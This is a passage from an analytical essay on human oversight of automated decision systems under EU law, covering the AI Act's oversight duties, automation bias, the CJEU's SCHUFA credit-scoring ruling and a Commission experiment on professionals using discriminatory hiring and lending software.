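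Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities may skip the double check if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26 still prohibits them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based on the software's output alone. In most cases they also need authorisation from a court or a comparable authority within 48 hours. A single officer could satisfy the first of these rules by adding some other evidence to the match.

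### What the five abilities leave out

Three of the five abilities concern knowledge and two concern power. None of them directly protects self-control. Ability (b) comes closest, but a person who knows that her attention drifts may still be unable to keep it on the screen. In Sterz and colleagues' example, a person monitors an uneventful fleet of autonomous vehicles. She could have all five abilities and still stop paying attention.

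Paragraph 1 arguably covers this case, because people cannot *effectively* oversee a system that demands more attention than they have. This reading is sensible and would bring Article 14 close to Sterz and colleagues' account of effective oversight. But it depends on the word "effectively", which the Act does not define. A provider can argue that the five abilities spell out what that word means, and that a boring job is the employer's responsibility.

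The abilities also concern the system more than the person it affects. An overseer can fully understand the ranking software without ever opening an applicant's file. Ability (d) depends on her being able to tell when to depart from a ranking, but Article 14 does not expressly require that she have the file or enough time to read it. This matters for responsibility because an overseer may know that the software wrongly rejects about one applicant in four hundred and still have no way to find out which one.

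The list in Article 14 also leaves out the overseer's intentions. The racist overseer in Sterz and colleagues' admissions example would have all five abilities and would use (d), the ability to override the system, to do harm. Someone else would have to notice the harmful overrides.

### What the provider and the deployer must each do

The provider is responsible for making the five abilities possible. Article 16, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems*, requires providers to ensure that their systems meet the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14. Providers must also run a quality management system, keep documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and correct faults later.

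Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Competence and training give an overseer epistemic access, and authority gives her causal power. An employee whose manager routinely reverses every override can press the override button but lacks authority, so she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. "Support" is the only word in Articles 14 and 26 that could readily cover self-control. It might mean regular breaks, a manageable number of cases or a colleague to take over, but the Act does not define it.

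The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately and keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

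These duties can cover errors that the overseer cannot see. If ranking software misreads a new file format, an overseer who checks only a sample of rejections may have no way of knowing. But an employer that compares each week's rejections by file type would see the rise for that format, and an employer that accepts a new format has some control over the input data. The overseer may therefore have an excuse for the error that her employer does not.

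The division of work also lets each organisation blame the other. Suppose a provider instructs reviewers to read the full CV before confirming a rejection, and an employer then gives one person four hundred CVs a day. The employer has broken Article 26, which requires it to follow the instructions. The case is less clear if the instructions do not mention workload, because the Act leaves the employer free to organise its own staff when it carries out the provider's measures. The provider can say it could not know the workload, and the employer can say it did everything the provider listed. A court would then have to decide whether an overseer with about a minute for each CV had the "necessary support".

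A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies the system substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants might therefore have to meet Article 14 itself. It would then need to know how the chatbot fails, and it may be unable to find this out alone. Once the high-risk rules apply, the 2026 amendment will require the original provider to tell a new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it the necessary technical access. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

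Deployers have these duties even if they do not control the technology. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50, published in the EU's Official Journal in November 2026, tie deployer status to responsibility for the decision to use a system, not to technical control over it. Article 50 covers transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, but the definition of "deployer" is the same throughout the Act. An employer that rents ranking software over the internet and cannot change its code would therefore still be its deployer.

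This approach avoids much of Matthias's argument about learning machines. Under the Act, someone has always decided to use the system, even if nobody can predict what it will do, and that decision is usually easy to trace. The approach also separates the employer from the overseer, who in most cases had no say in buying the software.

### Fines for organisations and no liability for the overseer

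Article 99 sets the fines, and Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces its amended text. A provider that breaches Article 16 or a deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €2 billion is therefore €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so the maximum for a firm with a turnover of €4 million is €120,000. Giving the authorities misleading information carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

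Article 14 is not on the list of provisions that carry these fines, but Article 16, which is, requires providers to comply with it. An organisation can be in breach even if no one has been harmed. For example, an employer that assigns an untrained employee to oversee its ranking software breaches Article 26 even if every ranking is correct.

When authorities set a fine, they consider how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, and how responsible the organisation was given the measures it had taken. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so if a benefits agency and a private bank make the same mistake, only the bank might have to pay.

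The Act does not make the overseer personally liable. Its penalties apply to "operators", a term that includes providers and deployers, and an employee who monitors a system for her employer is neither. But a deployer can be a natural person, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, so a self-employed recruiter who buys ranking software could be both its overseer and its deployer. She would have to meet the duties in Article 26 herself and could be fined.

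Article 99 does not directly shift liability onto end users, as Calero Valdez and colleagues feared the Act might, but the Act does not protect overseers either. An employer can still discipline an overseer, and national laws on negligence or crime still apply. The fines may even give employers a reason to collect evidence that could later count against her. For example, a signed training certificate helps an employer show that it met Article 26, but after a mistake it also makes it harder for the overseer to say that she did not know what to look for.

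### The legal effect of naming automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why the Act names this bias and no other. The Commission's first draft, of April 2021, already mentioned automation bias. The European Parliament referred to experiments in which people trusted AI more than their own judgement, but that explanation is not in the final recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons.

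Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty concerning automation bias falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of the right ones. Article 14 gives the duty to the provider, which controls the design of the screen and the instructions. But psychologists also trace the bias to tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, training and the social environment, all of which depend on the deployer or the overseer. Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers still have a similar duty, because the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14. They call this reading plausible, but no court has to accept it.

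They also warn that providers may treat the rule as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. They argue that a provider that never finds out whether its warnings make anyone more aware has not met the requirement.

Making overseers too aware of automation bias also carries risks. A cautious provider might design its system to make overseers doubt every output, and an overseer who then overrides correct rankings could harm the applicants who deserved their places. The Act does not mention what psychologists call algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate people's own errors more readily than errors they make by following a machine, in order to keep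 people in charge.

Proving a breach would be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused it. An overseer who accepts a wrong ranking might have been biased, or she might have weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake. Researchers usually establish the bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, which a court would rarely have the time or money to repeat. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the warnings overseers received and the time stamps of their decisions. If an employee approved two hundred rejections in ten minutes, an expert could say with some confidence that she was not reading them.

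Even then, an expert has to know what the right decision would have been. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a provider treats its recruitment tool as fair if it selects a minority group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's own test. The employer may still judge the selection fair, since inviting one more woman would have made the two rates equal. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such thresholds. An overseer who accepted the list might therefore have missed an unfair result or correctly judged a fair one.

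The rule has an uncertain effect on the overseer's own responsibility. If her employer has warned her about automation bias, it can argue that she knew the risk and accepted the ranking anyway. But from the warning she learns only that people tend to trust such software too much, not which of today's rankings is wrong. The warning weakens her excuse if she could have checked the case and did not bother, but it should not do so if the screen or the workload made checking impossible.

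Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards should require providers and deployers to keep up with research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. They admit that the best measure, testing each oversight arrangement for bias, would be too expensive for lawmakers to require everywhere. They also note that a decision could meet Articles 14 and 26 and still fall under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions.

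### How to test whether oversight is effective

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether an organisation complies with Article 14.

An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button, that the overseer has received training, and that someone has told her about automation bias. Such checks are cheap and familiar from other product-safety rules. But an organisation could pass every check while its overseers catch no errors, because having a stop button doesn't mean that anyone would press it at the right moment. The list also has no obvious end, since it could include each overseer's skills or the longest time she may work without a break.

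The alternative is to test the overseers themselves. Researchers could have them monitor a system for a set time, then record whether they noticed wrong outputs, intervened when they should have and overrode the system correctly. They could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining a ranking. These tests show whether oversight works, at least under test conditions, but they take time, money and people trained in experimental methods. Results from a hospital may not hold in a recruitment office, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat its tests after every software update or change of staff.

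Testing also raises the question of how many mistakes an overseer must catch, for which Article 14 sets no figure. If an employer hides twenty known mistakes among a thousand rankings and its overseer finds twelve, she has caught 60% of them. This may be far better than no oversight, or far worse than an applicant has a right to expect. Assessing her performance would also require knowing how many correct rankings she overturned.

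Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives no clear result. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organisation justifies its choice afterwards as the best available. The lack of standards would also hurt small firms, which may not be able to afford experts to tell them whether they are within the law. The paper reports no trial of either method, so it does not show how often checklists and tests would disagree.

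The choice between a test and a checklist affects who is responsible after a harm. An employer that has run the test above knows that its overseer misses eight errors in twenty. If it has the power to fix this and changes nothing, it cannot plausibly blame the next error on her carelessness. An employer that used only a checklist may believe in good faith that its oversight works. Organisations therefore have a reason to avoid testing, unless the authorities treat a failure to test as a fault in itself.

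### Standards, AI literacy and the new dates

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. Two years later, Langer and colleagues reported that the work relevant to human oversight was still in development, including a European framework on trustworthy AI and a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42105. In July 2026, Parliament and Council cited the late arrival of standards as one reason for delaying the high-risk rules, which suggests that providers still had no finished European standard for human oversight. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which its draft guidelines on classification describe as future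 work.

The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the high-risk rules. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Lawmakers cited the missing standards and delays in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

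The amendment also weakened the duty of AI literacy in Article 4, which applies to all AI systems and has been in force since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones. The training duty for overseers of high-risk systems remains in Article 26, but it does not apply until the new dates. Until then, the AI Act itself gives an employee who oversees ranking software little beyond the weaker duty, which does not entitle her to the knowledge she needs for the job.

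Under the amendment, Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into EU machinery law by August 2028. These must reflect Article 14, among other provisions, but need not reflect Article 26. The manufacturer of an AI-controlled assembly robot will therefore have to make oversight possible, but any duty on the factory to assign a competent and well-supported overseer will have to come from other rules, such as those on safety at work.

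The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider can keep selling the same model after that date without triggering the rules, because the test is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. If a private employer installs ranking software in November 2027 and its design stays the same, Articles 14, 16 and 26 will not apply to it, even if it wrongly rejects someone in 2031. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

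## The SCHUFA ruling: when the score is already the decision

The AI Act's rules on human oversight do not apply yet, but another EU law has restricted automated decisions since May 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its first ruling on Article 22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether an organisation can avoid this rule by having an employee take the final step.

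### A loan refused after a score

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness to banks and other businesses. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to calculate her score, which predicts, for example, whether she will repay a loan.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed wrong. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Wiesbaden's *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2021), the Dutch version of a German court's request for a ruling, SCHUFA replied that her score was 85.96%. It described its method in general terms but kept secret which facts it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that it made no recommendations and that its customers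 took the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

Formally, a person at the lender made the decision. Noguera writes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that a bank employee made the final refusal. The CJEU's account of the facts does not mention this employee, so it is unclear what the employee looked at besides the score.

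According to the Wiesbaden court, lenders can in theory decide each case themselves, but in practice the score determines whether they offer a contract and on what terms. A lender may refuse someone with a good score, for instance because she has no collateral, but a poor score leads to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. The court based this on the experience of data protection authorities. If it was right, employees could use their own judgement to refuse an applicant but rarely to approve one with a poor score.

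### Why the score counted as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU identified three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its introduction states that a decision "may include a measure". The CJEU therefore interpreted the word broadly and concluded that it can cover the result of a credit calculation. The second condition was not in dispute, since software produces the scores. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score almost always leads to refusal. It held that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly".

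The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the lender, which generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. The agency would not have to explain them to her, so two companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The CJEU asked how strongly SCHUFA's score, which was produced without human judgement, influenced the bank's decision, not whether anyone at the bank had read OQ's application. This reasoning could apply well beyond credit. On the day of the ruling, the Hamburg data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*. For example, if an employer interviews only the twenty applicants its software ranks highest,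 the ranking may count as the decision, even if a manager signs every rejection.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, even if the person affected does not invoke the prohibition. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

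These duties fall on the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to process personal data. A controller must also follow the GDPR's general principles, including fairness and accuracy, and be able to demonstrate that it does, which the GDPR calls accountability. After the ruling, SCHUFA could no longer say that it only supplied information. Ruth Boardman of the law firm Bird & Bird notes, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, that the duty to comply now falls on the agency "rather than just on the lender". The lender therefore remains responsible alongside the agency.

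The ruling left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to assess whether German law contained a valid exception. That court doubted that it did, because the German statute regulated how businesses use scores but not how agencies produce them.

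Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), welcomes the ruling but sees a practical difficulty. The same score can count as a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a threshold, but not at a bank that weighs it against other evidence. The agency must inform people before it processes their data, and at that point it may not know which kind of bank will buy the score. Genicot suggests that the EU could treat every credit score as a decision. In the United States, agencies must disclose scores to consumers whatever the scores are for.

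This difficulty also affects moral responsibility. An agency knows how it calculates a score but may not know how heavily a particular lender relies on it. It can find out by asking its customers or setting conditions in its contracts, so an agency that sells scores to thousands of lenders and never asks can hardly use its ignorance as an excuse.

### The explanation that the agency owes

A second case, C-203/22, concerned what the controller must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither provided "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor justified why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that judgment asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

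In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the ruling, the CJEU said that the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed without one unpaid bill from three years ago. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

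A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a general ban on access where trade secrets are involved. SCHUFA had cited secrecy when it refused to tell OQ how it weighted her data, and that claim alone would no longer be enough to deny her access.

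This duty resembles the answerability without fault that Kiener defends, because the company owes an explanation even if it made no mistake. But Kiener expects people to give their own reasons, while a company can meet the CJEU's requirements by describing a calculation. The customer may learn why the software produced a poor rating without learning why anyone thought one was necessary for a €10-a-month contract.

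The right to an explanation belongs to the person the decision affects. Neither ruling requires the agency to explain the score to the lender's staff. An applicant who uses her rights may therefore know more about her score than the employee who refused her.

### Required approval and the power to correct

Baum and Laux would call the employee a gate if the bank needed her signature, however routine it had become, and a switch if she could only step in to change a refusal. If she is a switch and rightly leaves a decision alone, her choice does not cause it, although she would have stopped a faulty one. If she intervenes, she is necessary for that particular outcome.

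A person can be both a gate and a switch, depending on where one draws the boundaries of the process. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route unless she overrides it. She is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. In the SCHUFA case, the bank employee is a gate if the process is the refusal of a loan, but there is no gate if the process is the scoring of OQ. The CJEU in effect chose the second description, because so little happened between the score and the refusal. Baum and Laux note that their causal analysis cannot settle whether the scoring or the refusal counts as the decision in law.

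They compare Article 22 of the GDPR with Article 14 of the AI Act.

| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 14 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with or without AI | High-risk AI systems, even if a person takes the final decision |
| Natural reading of the person's role, according to Baum and Laux | A gate, whose contribution keeps the decision from being solely automated | A switch, who can monitor the system and intervene |
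| Main duty | The controller must not take such decisions unless an exception applies | The provider must make effective oversight possible |
| Rights of the person affected | Under the contract and consent exceptions, to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision | None in the article itself |

Baum and Laux argue that a well-designed switch may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to require, and the SCHUFA case partly supports them. An employee who handles one application at a time cannot see that the scores are too low for, say, people who have recently moved house. A colleague who compares thousands of refusals with the bank's repayment records might notice, and could stop the bank from using the scores. Baum and Laux also cite research by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who found that algorithmic risk scores can make people's decisions worse and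 less fair, even when the decision is formally theirs.

But the claim compares good supervision with careless approval, and supervision can be just as ineffective. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes software that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019. It sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, which made them switches in Baum and Laux's sense. But they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

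If the person acting as a gate is ill or does not look at a file, nothing happens to the applicant until someone acts, whereas if the person acting as a switch is absent, the refusal goes out. A gate is therefore safer when wrong decisions are hard to reverse, provided the person does more than sign. A switch may be more useful when errors become visible only across many cases. Baum and Laux acknowledge that supervising from outside may be harder, because it requires constant attention without the involvement that comes from doing the work.

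Their criticism of Article 22 also concerns its wording more than its present effect. They say that under this wording it matters only whether a person was present, so a perfunctory signature could be enough. In the SCHUFA case, however, such a signature would not have taken the agency's score outside Article 22, because the CJEU looked at how much the score influenced the outcome. That test is closer to Article 14's concern with effectiveness, but Article 22 still doesn't describe what makes a good reviewer.

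A bank can use both roles. Baum and Laux suggest spreading oversight across several people, for instance one to handle individual decisions, one to review patterns and one to check legal compliance. This matters most when the employee who approves refusals is also supposed to watch for faults in the scoring, since she may be too involved in the process to judge it from a distance.

A reviewer needs more than distance from the process if her judgement depends on the system. Baum and Laux propose asking whether she could in principle have reached the same judgement without it. An employee who weighs a score against the applicant's income and savings passes this test. Someone who has learned from years of scores what a reliable borrower looks like may fail it, even when she overrules a score. She can still catch an odd result, but she is less likely to notice an error that affects all the scores.

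### What makes an intervention real

According to the EDPS, a decision can be automated even when a person supervises the system. If that person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS calls for a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it acted alone and set up effective oversight to match. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, but its reasoning is close to the CJEU's. The paper also covers organisations that use their own software, where there is no outside agency to hold responsible.

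The paper also warns that explanations can mislead, citing a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with the help of software. When the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An explanation like the one in C-203/22 might help an applicant contest a refusal but also make an employee more willing to accept it.

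In May 2026 the EDPS turned its advice into a list of measures, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Several measures protect causal power. The job description should state that the employee may override the system, and she should be able to halt it entirely without fear of reprisal. Other measures improve epistemic access, such as training based on known failures and a plain-language reason for each decision. When a decision has legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, more than one person should review the case independently, and there should be a procedure for settling disagreements.

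The checklist also covers self-control, which the five abilities in Article 14 barely address. It recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight, rotation between tasks and breaks after demanding decisions. After a failure, the organisation should look for the root cause instead of a scapegoat. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS advises against using it until the organisation has fixed the problem.

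Some of the measures would produce evidence about a case like OQ's. A bank could record how often its employees approve applicants with poor scores. If they almost never do, either the scores are nearly always right or the employees are not really deciding. To find out which, the bank could plant wrong scores in a test and see whether employees notice. It could also have employees assess old applications without the scores, as the checklist recommends in general terms, and compare the results. The checklist does not set a workload limit or an acceptable rate of missed errors, and the EDPS states that it is a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a formal test of compliance.

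### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, which also contained the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules. The most contested part of the new Article 22 concerns decisions that are necessary for a contract. In an interview with Vorniceanu (2026), published in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that necessity might come to depend on how a company designs its service instead of on whether it could do without automation. An online lender that promises an answer in thirty seconds could then argue that it needs automation, since no employee can work that fast.

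EU governments' first draft, in February 2026, dropped the Commission's change and kept the existing prohibition, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, by the German news site netzpolitik.org, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft restated in its introduction that people have a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

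The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In a summary of 24 November, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin mentioned no change to Article 22 and noted that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. The outcome is open because members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to this part of the package, which the privacy group noyb analysed in *Ranking*. For now, Article 22 applies as the CJEU interpreted it.

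### Which conditions the bank employee met

Nothing in the case suggests that the employee who refused OQ lacked self-control. Her job did not involve watching a screen for hours for a rare fault, although the number of applications she handled is not in the court documents.

The bank employee's causal power is harder to judge. If the refusal needed her signature, she could have withheld it, but that would not have given OQ a loan. She needed the power to approve one despite the score. If the bank's rules blocked every applicant below a threshold, she had only a pseudo-option. If she could have approved the loan but would have had to justify it to her manager, she had a real but unattractive option. The finding that poor scores almost always led to refusal fits both possibilities.

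Epistemic access is the condition that most clearly failed. If 85.96% is taken as the probability of repayment, about 86 in 100 people in OQ's group would repay, and the score could not show whether OQ was one of them. The employee also did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score or whether the entries OQ disputed were wrong. She might have learned more from OQ's income and bank records, if she had them and had time to read them. So she would have an excuse for an error in SCHUFA's data, but not for ignoring clear evidence in her own file. Either way, OQ could fairly ask her why she followed the score. She might honestly answer that the bank told her to, and the question would then go to her managers.

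Those managers could change the lending policy, and they knew or could easily have known that it relied on a calculation they could not examine. They therefore met the conditions of responsibility for that reliance, though not necessarily for any particular error. People at SCHUFA controlled the formula and the data. They may not have known about the error at first, but they had reason to check once OQ disputed the entries. SCHUFA later told the CJEU that it had erased the score, so people there had the power to correct it.

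The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so a bank that counted as the deployer of the scoring system would have to assign a trained overseer, and the provider would have to enable her to interpret the score. But if SCHUFA runs the software itself and sells only the result, SCHUFA may be both provider and deployer. The overseer would then work at SCHUFA, where she might discover a faulty pattern but could not grant a loan. The bank employee would have only the score, and the Act's oversight rules would not require anyone to tell her more about it.

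## The Commission's experiment with 1,411 professionals and a biased AI

The bank employee who refused OQ a loan could not examine the score she relied on. It is harder to excuse someone who knows how the software judges people and is free to ignore it. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether people in that position would stop software from discriminating, and published the results in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

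### Twelve choices between two applicants

The researchers wanted professionals to choose between real people, so they recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To measure how good an employee each would make, they had the applicants add up rows of four numbers for five minutes, and the average was 61 sums. To measure how good a borrower each would make, they asked how much the applicants would return if someone lent them 100 points and they turned these into 300. The applicants could keep everything, but on average they returned 108.

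The team then trained software to predict these results. One version used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence, which the experiment presented as an interview score. Another version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. Gaudeul and colleagues call the first version fair and the second discriminatory. They left gender and nationality out of the fair version because a subtler method had failed to protect both at once. Some experts the team later consulted doubted that leaving out information is enough to make software fair.

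In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each made twelve choices between two applicants. 460 of the professionals chose without software, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the discriminatory one. The software gave each applicant an overall grade on a five-step scale and a grade for each characteristic, so a user of the discriminatory version could see that it marked an applicant down for being a woman. The researchers told these users that relying on the software could lead them to discriminate. They also told everyone who had software that they could ignore it, and asked questions to check that people understood. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done, on average €6.00 for recruiters and €4.40 for bankers.

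The participants therefore had much of what Article 14 requires providers to make possible. They knew the software's main fault, could see what each grade was based on and could disregard the grade. They were users of the software, not separate supervisors, but AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, expects that the user will usually be the overseer when software supports a professional's decisions.

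### What the professionals did with the advice

When the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, participants chose that applicant only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory software as often as the fair one and did not rate the fair one as fairer. The researchers had predicted that participants would follow the fair software more.

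*Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary by the JRC's policy team, EU Policy Lab, reported that overseers had "largely ignored" the advice. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, likewise attributed their behaviour to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The 55% figure fits that explanation better than blind trust in a biased machine, since people who ignored both kinds of software would also follow them equally often. Warning people about the bias made no measurable difference to how much weight they gave the advice.

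Even this small weight affected who got the job or the loan. Without software, participants chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 times in 100, and they slightly preferred Germans to Italians. With the discriminatory software, they chose Italians less often and men more often, although the JRC's accounts differ on how much the choice between men and women changed. The final report's summary describes a new bias against women, while the detailed analysis finds that the bias against men shrank and that only male participants became biased against women. The fair software removed most of the preference for women but did not stop German participants from preferring Germans.

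Participants had stated their preferences before they saw any applicants, and 60% of them preferred Germans. These preferences affected their choices about as much with software as without it, so their biases and the software's added up. The economist T. A. Khan has raised the worry that fair software could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely by giving them better information. For example, a manager might hire a man unless a woman is at least two points better. If accurate software tells him that she scores 7 and the man 6, he hires the man. Without the software, he might have misjudged them as 8 and 5 and hired her. The experiment found no sign of this effect.

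The professionals would have earned more by following the software's recommendations. Bankers who had the discriminatory software got back about 110 points per loan, and would have got 120 by following it. Following the fair software would have brought in 115. Recruiters chose people who did about 60 sums. The people recommended by the discriminatory software did 65, and those recommended by the fair software did 61. The team did not test the software on new applicants, so these figures may overstate the gain.

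The result is harder to interpret because nobody had asked the participants to prevent discrimination, and they earned more by picking strong performers, which the discriminatory software was better at finding. A person whose only task was to look for unfair grades might have done better. But the conflict is realistic, because an employer that rewards recruiters for results and reminds them to be fair puts them in much the same position.

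### Whose perspective are we taking?

The team interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held workshops with seven of them. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination. They were happy to let software process data but doubted that it could judge an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule it and feedback on whether their past decisions had turned out well.

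When fairness conflicted with their employer's interests or instructions, the volunteers generally sided with the employer. One German banker asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Thirteen volunteers cannot represent 1,411 people, but their answers may explain why the warning had so little effect. A recruiter who thinks of discrimination as company policy may not see it as an error she is there to correct.

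Discrimination is one of the clearest harms that Article 14 is meant to prevent. The participants had power over the outcome and knew about the risk, but many may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. The Act can require a provider to explain its software and build an override, but it can't easily make users want to override the software for the right reasons, particularly if their employers would prefer that they didn't.

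### When people catch errors and when they don't

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. The review found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Pairing a person with AI helped when the person was better at the task and hurt when the AI was better.

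That pattern makes sense, because if the software is usually right and the person is less reliable, many of her corrections will be mistakes. But organisations tend to buy software because it outperforms their staff, which is Matthias's point about the clinic without a pathologist. The review compares each pair with the better of the person or the software working alone, so a pair can fail this test and still beat an unaided person.

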